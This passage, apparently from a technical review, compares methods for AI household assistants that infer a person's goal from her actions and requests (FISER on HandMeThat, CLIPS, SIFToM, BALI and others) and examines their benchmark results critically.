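GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a limited search found no HandMeThat scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Its figures show how one older model performed with four prompts, and are little evidence of how current language models would perform. Many newer models also reason at length before answering without being told to, which would make the difference between the second and third prompts less clear.

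### What naming the object added

Explicitly predicting the task improved GPT-4 Turbo's success only at Levels 2 to 4, although Wan and colleagues write that it improves success at every difficulty level for both GPT-4 Turbo and the Transformer. At Level 1, GPT-4 Turbo's score went from 82% to 80%, which is no real change.

The gains at the other levels were 11, 5 and 8 points. If there were 100 episodes per level, none of these gains is convincing alone, but together they raise GPT-4 Turbo's successes from 47 to 71 out of 300, or by about two and a half standard errors. Something in the third prompt probably helped.

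The third prompt gives GPT-4 Turbo an instruction to think step by step, a question about which object the person wants, and a worked example of reasoning about another person's intent. Any of these could have produced the gain. Writing out where things are before listing the moves might have helped even without any mention of what the person wanted. Wan and colleagues did not test a prompt with a step-by-step instruction but no mention of intent, which would be needed to separate these effects.

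The Transformer gives a cleaner comparison because they report results for both ways of training it:

| Transformer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| End-to-end, object named | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| Staged, object named | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| End-to-end, subgoal also named | 61.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Staged, subgoal also named | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

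The first two rows differ only in whether the network has to name the object before its first move. Naming it raised success by 18 points at Level 2 and 11 at Level 3, made little difference at Level 4, and may have lowered it by a few points at Level 1. This pattern is expected if naming the object helps the network work out what the person wants, and the Level 2 gain is large enough to be credible despite the small sample. This is the paper's best evidence for inferring intent before acting.

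Splitting the network in two then added almost 15 points at Level 1, five at Level 3 and almost nothing at the other levels. The headline model's entire Level 1 gain over the direct policy therefore comes from staged training. Level 1 requests are unambiguous, so this gain does not come from resolving ambiguity. Wan and colleagues suggest that planning and inferring intent need different internal representations, and that one network trained on both does each worse.

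The infer-first models also learned from labels that the direct policy never saw, but this objection is weaker for the object than for the subgoal. The direct policy trained on expert demonstrations that include picking up the right object, so its training data already identified the object. Naming the object makes the model produce this answer before its first move, which might only be "go to the sofa". The subgoal labels come from the program that generated the episode, which has access to the person's goal. Getting such labels in a real home would require repeatedly asking people what they were doing.

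The experiment includes no model that reads requests literally. Wan and colleagues argue that earlier work needed little more than a literal reading. The most ambiguous request that SayCan, a 2022 robot system from Google, handled was from a person who had spilled a coke and wanted something to clean it up, and the only cleaning tool around was a sponge. In the dusty document example, a literal reader choosing at random would be right about 3% of the time. But without a literal baseline across the whole test set, we can't tell from the FISER results how much the record of the requester's actions helps.

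### When naming the subgoal hurts

In the staged Transformer, naming the subgoal as well as the object lowered Level 1 success from 89.0% to 72.0% and raised Level 4 success from 42.7% to 51.0%. Success on Levels 2 and 3 did not change.

Applied to the version 2 test set, the drop at Level 1 means about 31 fewer successes and the rise at Level 4 means about 21 more, a net loss of around ten in 5,827 episodes, or 0.2 percentage points. In the end-to-end Transformer, the extra step also lowered the success rate by seven points at Level 2, which makes up two thirds of the test set, and the weighted mean fell from about 65.9% to 60.6%.

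The staged result depends on the mix of requests. Naming the subgoal would improve the weighted mean only if Level 4 requests were more than twice as common as Level 1 requests, and in the test set they are about 1.4 times as common. Neither number is much guide to a real home, where the balance of clear and hopelessly vague requests would depend on the people. An agent could also skip the step whenever the request is clear, but even if it always knew when to skip, the weighted mean would rise only from 67.8% to 68.2%, because so few episodes are at Levels 1 and 4.

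The Level 4 gain is also less certain than the Level 1 loss. With about 100 episodes per level, the loss is roughly three standard errors and the gain is a little over one, though both would be more certain if the three runs used different episodes.

Wan and colleagues explain the Level 1 loss by saying that the model doesn't need to know the person's goal when a request is clear, and that having to predict it leaves less capacity for planning moves. This explanation fits the end-to-end network, which does everything at once, but it fits the staged version less well because a separate network does the planning there.

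Another likely cause is that errors carry over from one stage to the next. At Level 1 the staged model named the subgoal correctly only 74.4% of the time. It then discarded the record of the person's actions and chose the object using this guess, and its accuracy in naming the object fell from 93.4% to 82.4%. A model asked for "the knife in the sink" shouldn't need to guess what the person is cooking, and a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong object even when the request is clear. The planner, which had trained only with true subgoals, also did worse. Success fell by six points more than the drop in object accuracy accounts for.

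GPT-4 Turbo's Level 1 score also fell, from 82% with the engineered prompt to 80% when the model had to name the object and 77% when it also had to name the goal. These drops are too small to mean much on their own.

### How the models failed

Wan and colleagues sorted GPT-4 Turbo's Level 2 failures with FISER prompts into three types, which can overlap. *Planning failure* (36%) covers going to the wrong place for an object, leaving out a step, or trying an impossible move. *Incorrect intention* (31%) means the model reasoned sensibly but chose the wrong object to fetch. *Redundant behaviour* (23%) means handing the person something that is already where she wants it, or something she has just put down.

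These appear to be shares of the failures, of which there were 64 if GPT-4 Turbo played 100 episodes. About 23 episodes would then have had planning failures, which is close to the figure of around 20% in the longer version of the paper and to the 20% of Level 1 episodes that GPT-4 Turbo failed even though the request was clear. Incorrect intention and redundant behaviour add up to 54%, so mistakes about what the person wanted were still more common than planning failures.

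In one episode, a person was handling soup, and GPT-4 Turbo brought her a radish because "radish is a component of some soups". That guess would have been reasonable in many real kitchens, but nobody cooks in version 2, so a person handling soup is putting it away or serving it. Some of the benchmark's goals go further against common sense. "Loading the dishwasher" means putting dishes in the sink, and "collecting aluminum cans" means putting all drinks of one kind into the bin, even if they are milk. A model that relies on general knowledge of households can therefore be at a disadvantage against one that has learned only the benchmark's rules.

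The trained Transformer made almost no planning mistakes at Level 2 and rarely handed back things the person had finished with. When it failed, it had usually chosen the wrong object. Wan and colleagues conclude that prompting can't give a language model the planning and social reasoning that the task needs. But the two models faced different planning problems. The Transformer picked from a list of possible moves and saw the result of each move before choosing the next. GPT-4 Turbo had to write out the whole sequence at once, with no list and no feedback. If it forgot to open the refrigerator, a mistake the Transformer could not make, the attempt failed. Part of the 27-point gap comes from this difference.

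At Level 3, the staged Transformer's intermediate predictions named the correct object 76.5% of the time, but the model succeeded in only 52.3% of episodes. The gap was 4 points at Level 1 and 25 at Level 4. If planning mistakes are rare, a model that identifies the right object should nearly always deliver it. Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have scored the object prediction at every step of an episode, including the steps after somebody has picked the object up, when the log already shows which object it is. The accuracy figure would then overstate how often the model identified the wanted object before it acted.

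They also tested how clutter affected GPT-4 Turbo by removing objects irrelevant to the person's goal. With only relevant objects left, it succeeded in just under 85% of episodes, and its success rate fell sharply as they put the others back. They take this as evidence that language models struggle to pick out what matters in a long scene description. That may be so, but the filter used the person's true goal, so it gave the model a good deal of information about that goal as well as shortening the text. The test therefore doesn't separate the difficulty of handling a long description from the difficulty of inferring the goal.

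### Does the model beat people?

The Transformer scored 52.3% at Level 3 with the object named, and 51.0% at Level 4 with the subgoal also named. People scored 40% and 30% at those levels. All four scores come from the fully observable setting, so people did not score lower because they saw less of the house.

The human scores may rest on only ten episodes each, though. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%, and three in ten with 7% to 65%. The model's scores are well inside both ranges.

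A better test comes from version 1, with its 25 human episodes per level. For the FISER paper, Wan and colleagues tested the trained Transformer on part of version 1, keeping only "bring me" requests with goals that also appear in version 2. These are its results with the object named:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, version 2 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
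| Transformer, part of version 1 | 89.7 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 40.7 |
| People, all of version 1 | 92 | 80 | 36 | 16 |

At Level 3 the Transformer's success fell by almost half, to below the human score. Since the goals and types of request match, the main remaining difference is version 2's rule for interrupting the person when her past actions point to what she wants next. Much of the Transformer's Level 3 success in version 2 therefore depends on the person being interrupted at helpful moments, which real people would not reliably provide.

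Its advantage at Level 4 seems better supported. People succeeded in 4 of 25 episodes, which makes a true rate above about 36% unlikely, and the Transformer reached 40.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the people played episodes from the whole of version 1. But since Level 4 requests are unsolvable by design, a model that beats people there has probably learned patterns in the program's choices. The trained models saw thousands of examples of each goal, while the people got an introduction to the possible locations, objects and tasks. Wan and colleagues also noticed that the program does not generate each goal equally often at each level, and that Seq2Seq, the small network from their first paper, did well on only a few goals.

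A household robot could gain something similar by learning one family's habits. But it would need to learn them from that family, and a score earned by learning patterns in the program's behavior doesn't show that it could do so.

### An earlier system built on logical rules

Before FISER, the best published HandMeThat results came from a system that does not use a large language model. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning*, had a robot learn logical rules that connect what people do with what they want. One rule might say that somebody who walks slowly into the bedroom, switches on the television and sits on the sofa wants to watch television. The system scores each possible goal, g, by how well the rules that point to it fit what the person has done:

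- P(g | v, h) ∝ exp[Σ αᶠ × ξᶠ(g | v, h)]

The sum runs over all the rules for g, where h is the person's history so far, v is her current action and the state of the house, ξᶠ measures how well rule f applies, and αᶠ is a weight the system learns for that rule. The robot takes the most probable goal, chooses actions that help with it, and updates its guess as she continues to act. This is an infer-first method, and people can read the rules behind its guess. But people must define the basic properties and relations by hand, and Cao and colleagues note that the quality of the rules depends on those definitions. The formula also has no term for the words of a request, so it is unclear how the method uses them.

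On version 1 of HandMeThat, with up to 40 steps per episode, the system improved on Seq2Seq mainly where intent matters:

| Version 1, partially observable | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 25.5 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Logic-guided system | 27.7 | 24.8 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The gain is only about two points at Level 1 and between 14 and 17 points at the other levels. This supports inferring intent before acting, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

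Wan and colleagues list the logic-guided scores next to FISER's higher scores on part of version 1. Their table's caption labels all the results fully observable, but Cao and colleagues label their own results partially observable. The two systems also had different step limits, and FISER's test covered only a subset of the episodes.

Wan and colleagues give four reasons for considering the comparison fair. The logic-guided system has knowledge of the possible goals built in by hand, while FISER learns from simplified goal labels. The logic-guided system uses hand-written rules to extract information from the text, and FISER receives the scene in symbolic form, so neither has to interpret raw text unaided. Cao and colleagues used only a small set of the 69 goal templates, whereas FISER was trained on 25. The logic-guided system had access to every object in the house, at least during training,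 and never learned to search.

The paper by Cao and colleagues gives some support for the last point. They write that the robot has a complete observation of the environment, which does not fit with a partially observable test. Its successful episodes took a little over four moves on average, about as many as it takes to walk straight to the right object. But a system can see the whole environment in training and only part of it in testing, and the other three reasons do not settle whether that happened here.

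The largest gap, 62 points, is at Level 1, where the request is clear and there is no intent to infer. Most of that gap must come from differences in how well the methods find and deliver the object, so it is weak evidence about which is better at inferring intent. At Level 3 the gap is only about seven points. Cao and colleagues had not released their HandMeThat code when Wan and colleagues submitted the FISER paper.

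## CLIPS: inferring the goal from movements and words together

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), designed by Tan and colleagues, keeps a probability for every goal the person might have, whereas FISER commits to one object before acting. Tan and colleagues also compared CLIPS in a simulated household with a literal listener, a method that reads the request literally. FISER's tests include no such method.

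Inverse planning infers what people want from what they do, assuming they act sensibly. For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates how likely someone with that goal would be to move and speak as this person did. It then picks the action that should take the person and the assistant the least effort on average, giving more weight to likelier goals.

### A person who plans for two

CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal, g, from a known list and has worked out a joint policy, π, for reaching it with the agent. The policy specifies what each of them should do in any state of the house. She carries out her own part and expects the agent to do the rest.

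People do not always take the best step, so the policy is a set of probabilities. For her action a_h and the agent's action a_r in state s:

- π(a_h, a_r | s) ∝ exp[−β × Q(s, a_h, a_r)]

Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the pair take those actions next, and β sets how reliably she chooses lower-cost actions. If one action leads to a total cost of 5 and another to 6, she is 2.7 times as likely to take the first when β is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 2. CLIPS tries 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and gives more weight to those that better explain her behaviour, so if she wanders about, her movements count for less as evidence of her goal.

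She may also speak. The model of how she chooses her words has four steps:

1. The program runs the joint policy forward to see what she expects both of them to do.
2. It keeps the actions that people are likely to mention, such as picking up an item. Tan and colleagues chose these by hand.
3. It draws a random few of them, up to four in the household test, and writes them as a formal command, such as "you hand me key 1, where key 1 is blue".
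4. A language model turns the command into an English sentence.

To interpret a real request, CLIPS uses the fourth step in reverse. The language model receives a command and some example translations, and its output is the probability of the person's actual sentence, u, as a translation of that command. CLIPS adds this up over all the commands, c, that her plan could have produced:

- P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

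The language model does nothing else. It does not choose a goal or an action, and nobody trained it for the task.

The speaker in CLIPS is simpler than the one in HandMeThat, which used the Rational Speech Acts model. She picks what to say at random from her plan, without comparing her sentence with others she could have used. But CLIPS can score any wording that a language model can handle, whereas HandMeThat's requests all came from templates.

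Tan and colleagues used older OpenAI models without chat training, because chat-trained models tend to put too much probability on a single answer. OpenAI has since withdrawn one of them, so nobody can reproduce part of the results exactly.

### Turning evidence into probabilities

CLIPS starts with equal probabilities for all the goals on its list and updates them with Bayes' rule:

- P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(a_t | s_t, π) × P(u_t | s_t, π)

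The product runs over each moment t that the agent has observed, and a_t is the person's action at that moment. The word term applies only when she speaks. The original formula also has terms for whether she speaks at all and for how the house changes in response to actions, but these cancel out because they do not depend on her goal.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A person puts three plates on a table, stops, and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" Suppose she can only be laying the table for three or for four, and both are equally likely at first. If she were laying it for four, she would probably have gone back for another plate, and might have asked for a plate as well as the cutlery.

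| | Table for three | Table for four |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that she would move like this | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance that she would say this | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability from movements alone | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability from words alone | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability from both | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For the last row, the two products are 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 0.09 is 90% of their sum. Neither her words nor her movements are strong evidence alone, but both favor the same goal. Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as her words and movements are independent given her plan, which CLIPS assumes.

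### Choosing the cheapest action on average

The agent then needs to act, even if it is still unsure of the goal. CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

- best a_r = the a_r that minimises Σ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a_h, a_r)

Each i is a combination of a goal and a policy, wᵢ is its probability from the update, and Qᵢ is the cost of reaching that goal after the action.

In the example, suppose a missing place setting has a penalty of 3, because someone has to get up during dinner, and an extra one has a penalty of 1.

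| Probability of a table for three | Expected cost of bringing three sets | Expected cost of bringing four sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |

With one source of evidence, bringing three sets and bringing four are equally good choices, even though a table for three is three times as likely as a table for four. With both sources, three sets are clearly better. An agent that acted on the most likely goal would bring three sets in either case, ignoring how much worse a missing setting is than an extra one.

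### Why the agent ignores its own inaction

The joint policy gives a probability for the agent's actions as well as the person's. Tan and colleagues point out that using both as evidence, as earlier work on cooperative inference did, goes wrong when the observer is also the helper. If an agent that has not moved yet treats its own inaction as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that she probably has a goal that doesn't require its help, which gives it a reason to keep doing nothing.

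To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose the agent would have stood still with probability 0.8 under the plan for three and 0.2 under the plan for four, because there is more to carry for four. Counting its own stillness as evidence would raise the probability of a table for three from 0.90 to 0.97, although the agent has learned nothing new about her.

CLIPS avoids this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the evidence. The agent chose them by its own rule rather than the person's plan, so they aren't evidence of her goal. CLIPS still uses what she does in response to infer that goal.

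### Results in a simulated household

VirtualHome is a simulator of household activities. Tan and colleagues wrote 25 problems for it in three scenarios: preparing food, setting a table, and putting out drinks. The agent has a list of 6 possible goals in the first scenario and 12 in each of the others. In every problem, the person takes some actions and makes at least one request. In ten problems she makes more than one, such as "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!"

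The requests leave out the number or type of items she wants. For example, "Can you get two glasses?" could mean wine glasses or water glasses. The test does not cover another common ambiguity, where the type is clear but the listener has to work out which particular cup or book she means.

The literal listener uses a language model to score how well the request fits each command that the agent could carry out in the current scene. It then picks a command at random, with probability proportional to its score, and carries it out. It has no information about the person's goal or movements. Tan and colleagues averaged its results over ten draws. They also tested two cut-down versions of CLIPS, one that uses only the person's words and one that uses only the person's actions.

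Precision is the share of a method's chosen ways of helping that were right. Recall is the share of the right ways of helping that the method chose. Plan length and the cost to the person are relative to CLIPS, and higher numbers are worse.

| VirtualHome | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
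| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 | 1.54 |

CLIPS brought everything the person needed, and about one in eight of its actions was unnecessary. The literal listener missed 30% of what she needed, and over a third of its actions were wrong. Reaching the goal with the literal listener's help took 1.48 times as many steps. The difference in precision (the share of actions that were correct) is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 25 problems.

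CLIPS and the literal-reading method had the same scene and request and used language models from the same family, so the gap between their results shows what the person's goal and movements add to her words.

Two details of the literal listener probably make the gap look bigger, though. It stops collecting items after carrying out the request, so the person has to fetch everything else herself, whereas a real household robot that took requests literally could take another request. Its commands also contain at most four pick-ups. If each pick-up covers one item, as it seems to, the literal listener could never bring three forks and three knives in response to a single request, however well it understood the words.

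Inferring the goal from words alone or actions alone helped less. These versions were no more precise than the literal listener, but they missed fewer of the items the person needed. The words-only version had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.59, so it mostly erred by fetching too much. An agent that is unsure how many items are needed and treats a missing item as worse than a surplus one would also fetch too much.

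### Results in the puzzle game

The other test used Doors, Keys & Gems, a game of keys and locked doors. The person wants one of four coloured gems. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The agent can fetch keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems. In each of the 30 problems, the person moves around the grid and gives only one instruction, because a second would have made her goal obvious.

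Tan and colleagues also showed these problems to 100 people in the United States. Each person judged 15 problems, marking every gem the player might want and the keys or doors the robot should deal with.

| Puzzle game | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
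| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, least effort | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, random match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

In this game, words were much more useful than movements. The words-only version of CLIPS far outperformed both literal listeners because it considered which plans would lead someone to make the player's request. In one problem, the player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. The literal listeners fetch only one, while CLIPS fetches both.

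CLIPS's judgements also correlated closely with the human raters' average, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways of helping. A typical individual rater's correlation with that average was about 0.85. CLIPS chose the best way to help more often than people did, but the right answers came from working out the most efficient route, which a planning program does better than a person looking at a screen.

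GPT-4V's result is weak evidence about whether language models can infer goals. It saw the last frame of the animation that the human raters watched, and its answers often misdescribed the picture. It referred to keys that did not exist and overlooked which gems were behind which doors, though its reasoning about what keys are for was mostly sound. Tan and colleagues suggest that a written description of the layout might have helped it a good deal. The conference version of their paper had minor errors in GPT-4V's assistance scores, and the table shows the corrected figures.

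### Hedging, committing and continuing to watch

Tan and colleagues also tested a version of CLIPS that infers goals in the same way but then draws one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if that were the answer. In the household test, this lost most of the benefit:

| VirtualHome | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, lowest expected cost | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
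| CLIPS, one goal drawn at random | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| CLIPS, keeps watching | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Actions only, keeps watching | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

When CLIPS drew one goal at random, its precision and recall were no better than the literal listener's. The choice rule matters in one puzzle where the player asks the robot to unlock a red door, and doors 2 and 3 are both red. CLIPS estimates that she probably wants the blue gem but may want the green one. Door 3 leads to both gems, and opening door 2 would put the green gem out of reach. The lowest-cost rule opens door 3, while the version that draws one goal opens door 2 about 66% of the time.

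FISER also acts on a single guess, but it uses its best guess instead of a random draw. That should work better, though Tan and colleagues did not test it. But a system that names only one object can't choose an action that helps with two likely goals.

In the main results, CLIPS stopped updating its probabilities once it had heard the request, so that it had the same information as the human raters. The last two rows of the table show the results when it kept updating while it helped. The actions-only version improved the most, and its plans were then only 3% longer than those of the original CLIPS. The full version's plan length went up because of one problem in which the agent and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other. So in this household, the person's words were useful mainly when the agent had to commit immediately, because an agent that could keep watching could learn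 nearly as much from what she did next.

Hedging fails when the probabilities are wrong. In one puzzle, the player's moves were inefficient for the gem she wanted, and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. Under the lowest-cost rule, the assistant then confidently did the wrong thing, while the version that drew a goal at random sometimes picked the right one by luck.

### When the true goal is not on the list

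In all 55 problems, CLIPS's list of possible goals includes the true one. The list has four goals in the puzzle game and up to twelve in the household scenarios, far fewer than in HandMeThat. CLIPS checks every goal on the list, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are many more goals, plans and commands. They suggest sampling only the most likely ones.

The list of goals also gives the agent some of what it is meant to infer. Every table-setting goal with cutlery has the same number of plates, forks and knives, so an agent that infers the person wants three plates also knows to bring three forks. A family with two adults and a baby might want three plates but only two sets of cutlery. No goal on the list covers that, so CLIPS would bring one set too many.

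The problem becomes worse when none of the listed goals fits. Suppose the person in the worked example is packing her plates because she is moving house. Both listed goals would explain her movements badly. If the probabilities of her movements under those goals fell from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.006 and 0.002, Bayes' rule would still give a table for three a probability of 0.75, because it only compares the listed goals with each other. The agent would be as confident as before and would fetch cutlery when she needed a box.

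The adjustable β helps somewhat when a person's movements do not suit any listed goal. Such movements are best explained by a low β, which makes them weak evidence for any goal. But CLIPS has no "none of these" option, so the agent still helps with something on the list.

Several other features of the tests favour CLIPS. Tan and colleagues wrote the problems to require context, so the results do not show how CLIPS handles ordinary, clear requests. The person is a program that follows an efficient joint plan towards the true goal, and departs from that plan only once the agent seems ten times more likely to be acting at random than to be following it. CLIPS also cannot ask her anything. It chooses actions only by how useful they are for the goals it is considering, and gives no weight to learning which goal is right.

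### Language models on the same puzzles

Later work tests whether a language model can make these inferences without a planner or a formula. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) adapts 16 of the puzzle layouts into a test called Instruction Inference. Of its 20 problems, 8 have clear instructions, 6 have incomplete ones and 6 have ambiguous ones. The language models received the layouts as text, which avoids GPT-4V's difficulty with pictures.

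The study tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma-3-27B. Each model had to say whether the instruction was clear, infer which gem the player wanted, and write out a plan. The short prompt explained the game with two worked problems. The long prompt had seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and extra rules such as inferring the player's gem from her movements and words. The 52 human participants, students in technical subjects, received nearly the same information as was in the short prompt and solved ten problems each.

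| | Found the right gem | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, long prompt | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, short prompt | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, long prompt | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, short prompt | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, long prompt | 30% | 30% |
| People | 80% | 71% |

With the short prompt, models often interpreted requests too literally. When the player said "Can you unlock this red door?" and a blue door was also in her way, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often treated unlocking the red door as the whole task. People made a different kind of mistake. In the problem where they did worst, the player asked for "the red key" while walking towards a blue one, and one of the two red keys was locked away. Only 56% of people worked out which gem she wanted, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the long prompt both got it right.

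Saad and colleagues conclude that the two larger models match human performance when they have the long prompt. The evidence is limited because 20 problems are too few to show small differences. GPT-4o answered 17 correctly (85%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. They also chose to use seven examples after trying different numbers. If they did this on the same 20 problems, the long prompt's scores are probably a little too high. Both prompts tell the model to work out the intended gem before it plans, so the study does not show whether this is better than planning without that step.

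The models were poor at recognising clear instructions. With the short prompt, the published scores imply that all three models labelled all eight clear instructions as unclear. With the long prompt, they still mislabelled four or five of the eight. An agent that treats every request as if it had a hidden meaning may do more than the person wanted.

### When the words are hard to hear

CLIPS assumes that the agent receives the exact words, but a robot in a kitchen with a fan running may hear "potato" when the person said "tomato". *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the same approach to unclear speech.

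Their system first turns the speech into text and uses a language model to translate the text into a task for the robot. If the task is valid and its probability is above a threshold, the robot does it. Otherwise the system infers the likely shared goals from the person's movements and combines them with what it heard:

- P(r | a, T) ∝ P(r | T) × Σ P(a | h) × P(G)

T is the transcript, a is what the person has done, and each shared goal G consists of the person's part, h, and the robot's part, r. In one demonstration, a person had put a bowl and milk on the table, and the speech software transcribed her as asking for the "CD box". There was no CD in sight, so the system chose the cereal.

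Because of the threshold, the system skips goal inference when the words seem clear enough. This protects clear requests from a wrong guess about the goal, but a word the software confidently mishears could also pass the threshold.

Ying and colleagues tested this in VirtualHome 2 with 3,080 recordings, made from 280 spoken instructions by adding noise, accents or wrong words.

| | Chose the right task | Trials in which the help slowed the person down |
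|---|---|---|
| Speech software and language model | 64% | over 18% |
| Gemini Pro, with speech and the person's actions | 70% | over 18% |
| SIFToM | 74% | 10.2% |
| People | 80% | 4.2% |

SIFToM chose the right task only four percentage points more often than Gemini Pro, a Google model that had the same list of goals and a description of the person's actions. But SIFToM's mistakes did less harm, because the items it chose in those cases were still part of the shared goal 69.7% of the time, compared with less than 40% for the other systems. In a smaller test with 36 videos of a person making breakfast with a robot, SIFToM was right 83% of the time, compared with 64% for Gemini Pro with video and 100% for people. SIFToM needs a full list of goals in advance, which Ying and colleagues say limits its use in more complex settings.

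### Replacing the planner and the list

Two more recent systems use a language model for parts of the method that Tan and colleagues built by hand. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) replaces the planner with a language model. In its task, a person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces, and each sees only a flat picture of how it should look from their own side. For each picture the person might have, the language model predicts what she would do and compares the predictions with what she did. A separate program checks that every move the robot proposes is physically possible.

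Five graduate students worked with the robot in three conditions: the full system, the system without goal inference, and a policy learned by trial and error. The full system needed fewer steps than the other two, and participants trusted it more. The second condition is a fairly direct test, with real people, of inferring the goal first, because it removes only the inference and keeps the language-model planner. Five people are too few to tell how large the benefit is.

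Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, also removed the fixed list of goals. In their shared-cooking system, BALI, a language model proposes dishes that fit what a person says and does, such as saying "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starting to boil water. It scores each dish against the person's words and actions, and drops or adds dishes as the person continues. The robot then plans several steps ahead, scoring each possible action by how well it serves the likely dishes and the person's stated preferences. Actions that help with several dishes score higher, much as CLIPS favoured the door that led to two gems. BALI can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

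Ghose and colleagues report that BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than either an earlier system that infers open-ended goals from dialogue or versions of BALI that used only words or only actions. Unlike CLIPS, BALI can consider a dish that nobody listed in advance. But the language model has to generate the right dish, and its scores are judgements of plausibility. CLIPS calculates its probabilities from the effort each plan takes, so people can check them against the plan, which they can't do with a language model's score for "pasta".

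## Situated Instruction Following: acting now or watching the person first

CLIPS and its successors learn from whatever the person does in front of them. In a real house, the person may leave the room, and the robot then has to choose between starting on the request and following them to find out more. Following takes time, which is wasted if the request was already clear. Situated Instruction Following, the benchmark by Min and colleagues, tests how well language-model agents make this choice.

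The agent has less to infer here than in HandMeThat. It usually needs to work out where the person will be or where she put something, and doesn't need to know why she wants the object. One of the benchmark's requests is "Bring a shoe to me. I will be washing vegetables." Washing vegetables is unrelated to the shoe, but it suggests she is heading for the kitchen.

### The test

The benchmark runs in Habitat 3.0, a household simulator with human figures that walk around. The agent has the body of Spot, a four-legged robot with a camera on its arm. At each time step it can move forward 17 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees, pick something up or put something down.

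Before it hears any request, the agent explores the house while nothing moves. It gets one and a half times as many steps as it needs to map every room. The program then moves some objects without the agent's knowledge, gives it a request with a hint, and allows it 600 steps to finish. There are three types of task:

| Task type | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Only objects that don't matter for the request | "Put a book on the couch" |
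| Moved object | The object she wants moved again | She asks for a cup to go in the bedroom, and adds that she took the cup with her and is washing her face |
| Moving person | The person, who starts walking as she speaks | "Bring a cup to me. I will be washing my face" |

The benchmark has 80 validation tasks and 80 test tasks of each type, in ten houses. All the wording comes from templates, and the hints are always true.

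A request to bring a cup to someone washing her face is clear if the house has one bathroom but ambiguous if it has three. Human reviewers labelled each task as clear or ambiguous on this basis. In an ambiguous task, the agent can resolve the doubt by watching which way the person goes.

Min and colleagues added a rule to the moving-person tasks to reward agents that watch only when they need to. If the request is clear and the agent follows the person for more than 50 steps, the task counts as a failure, even if she gets her cup. The rule doesn't apply to ambiguous tasks. The person walks 8 centimetres per step, so she covers about 4 metres in 50 steps.

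Their main score, success weighted by path length (SPL), also takes account of detours:

- SPL = the average over all tasks of s × L* / max(L, L*)

Here, s is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, L is the length of the agent's route, and L* is the length of the route taken by an oracle agent that receives the correct plan. If the oracle needs 150 steps and the agent succeeds in 300, the agent scores 0.5 for that task.

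### Two agents and one question

*Reasoner* uses GPT-4o to read a text description of the robot's map and pick the next action from a list that includes going to a room, grabbing an object and following the human. After each action, GPT-4o receives an updated description.

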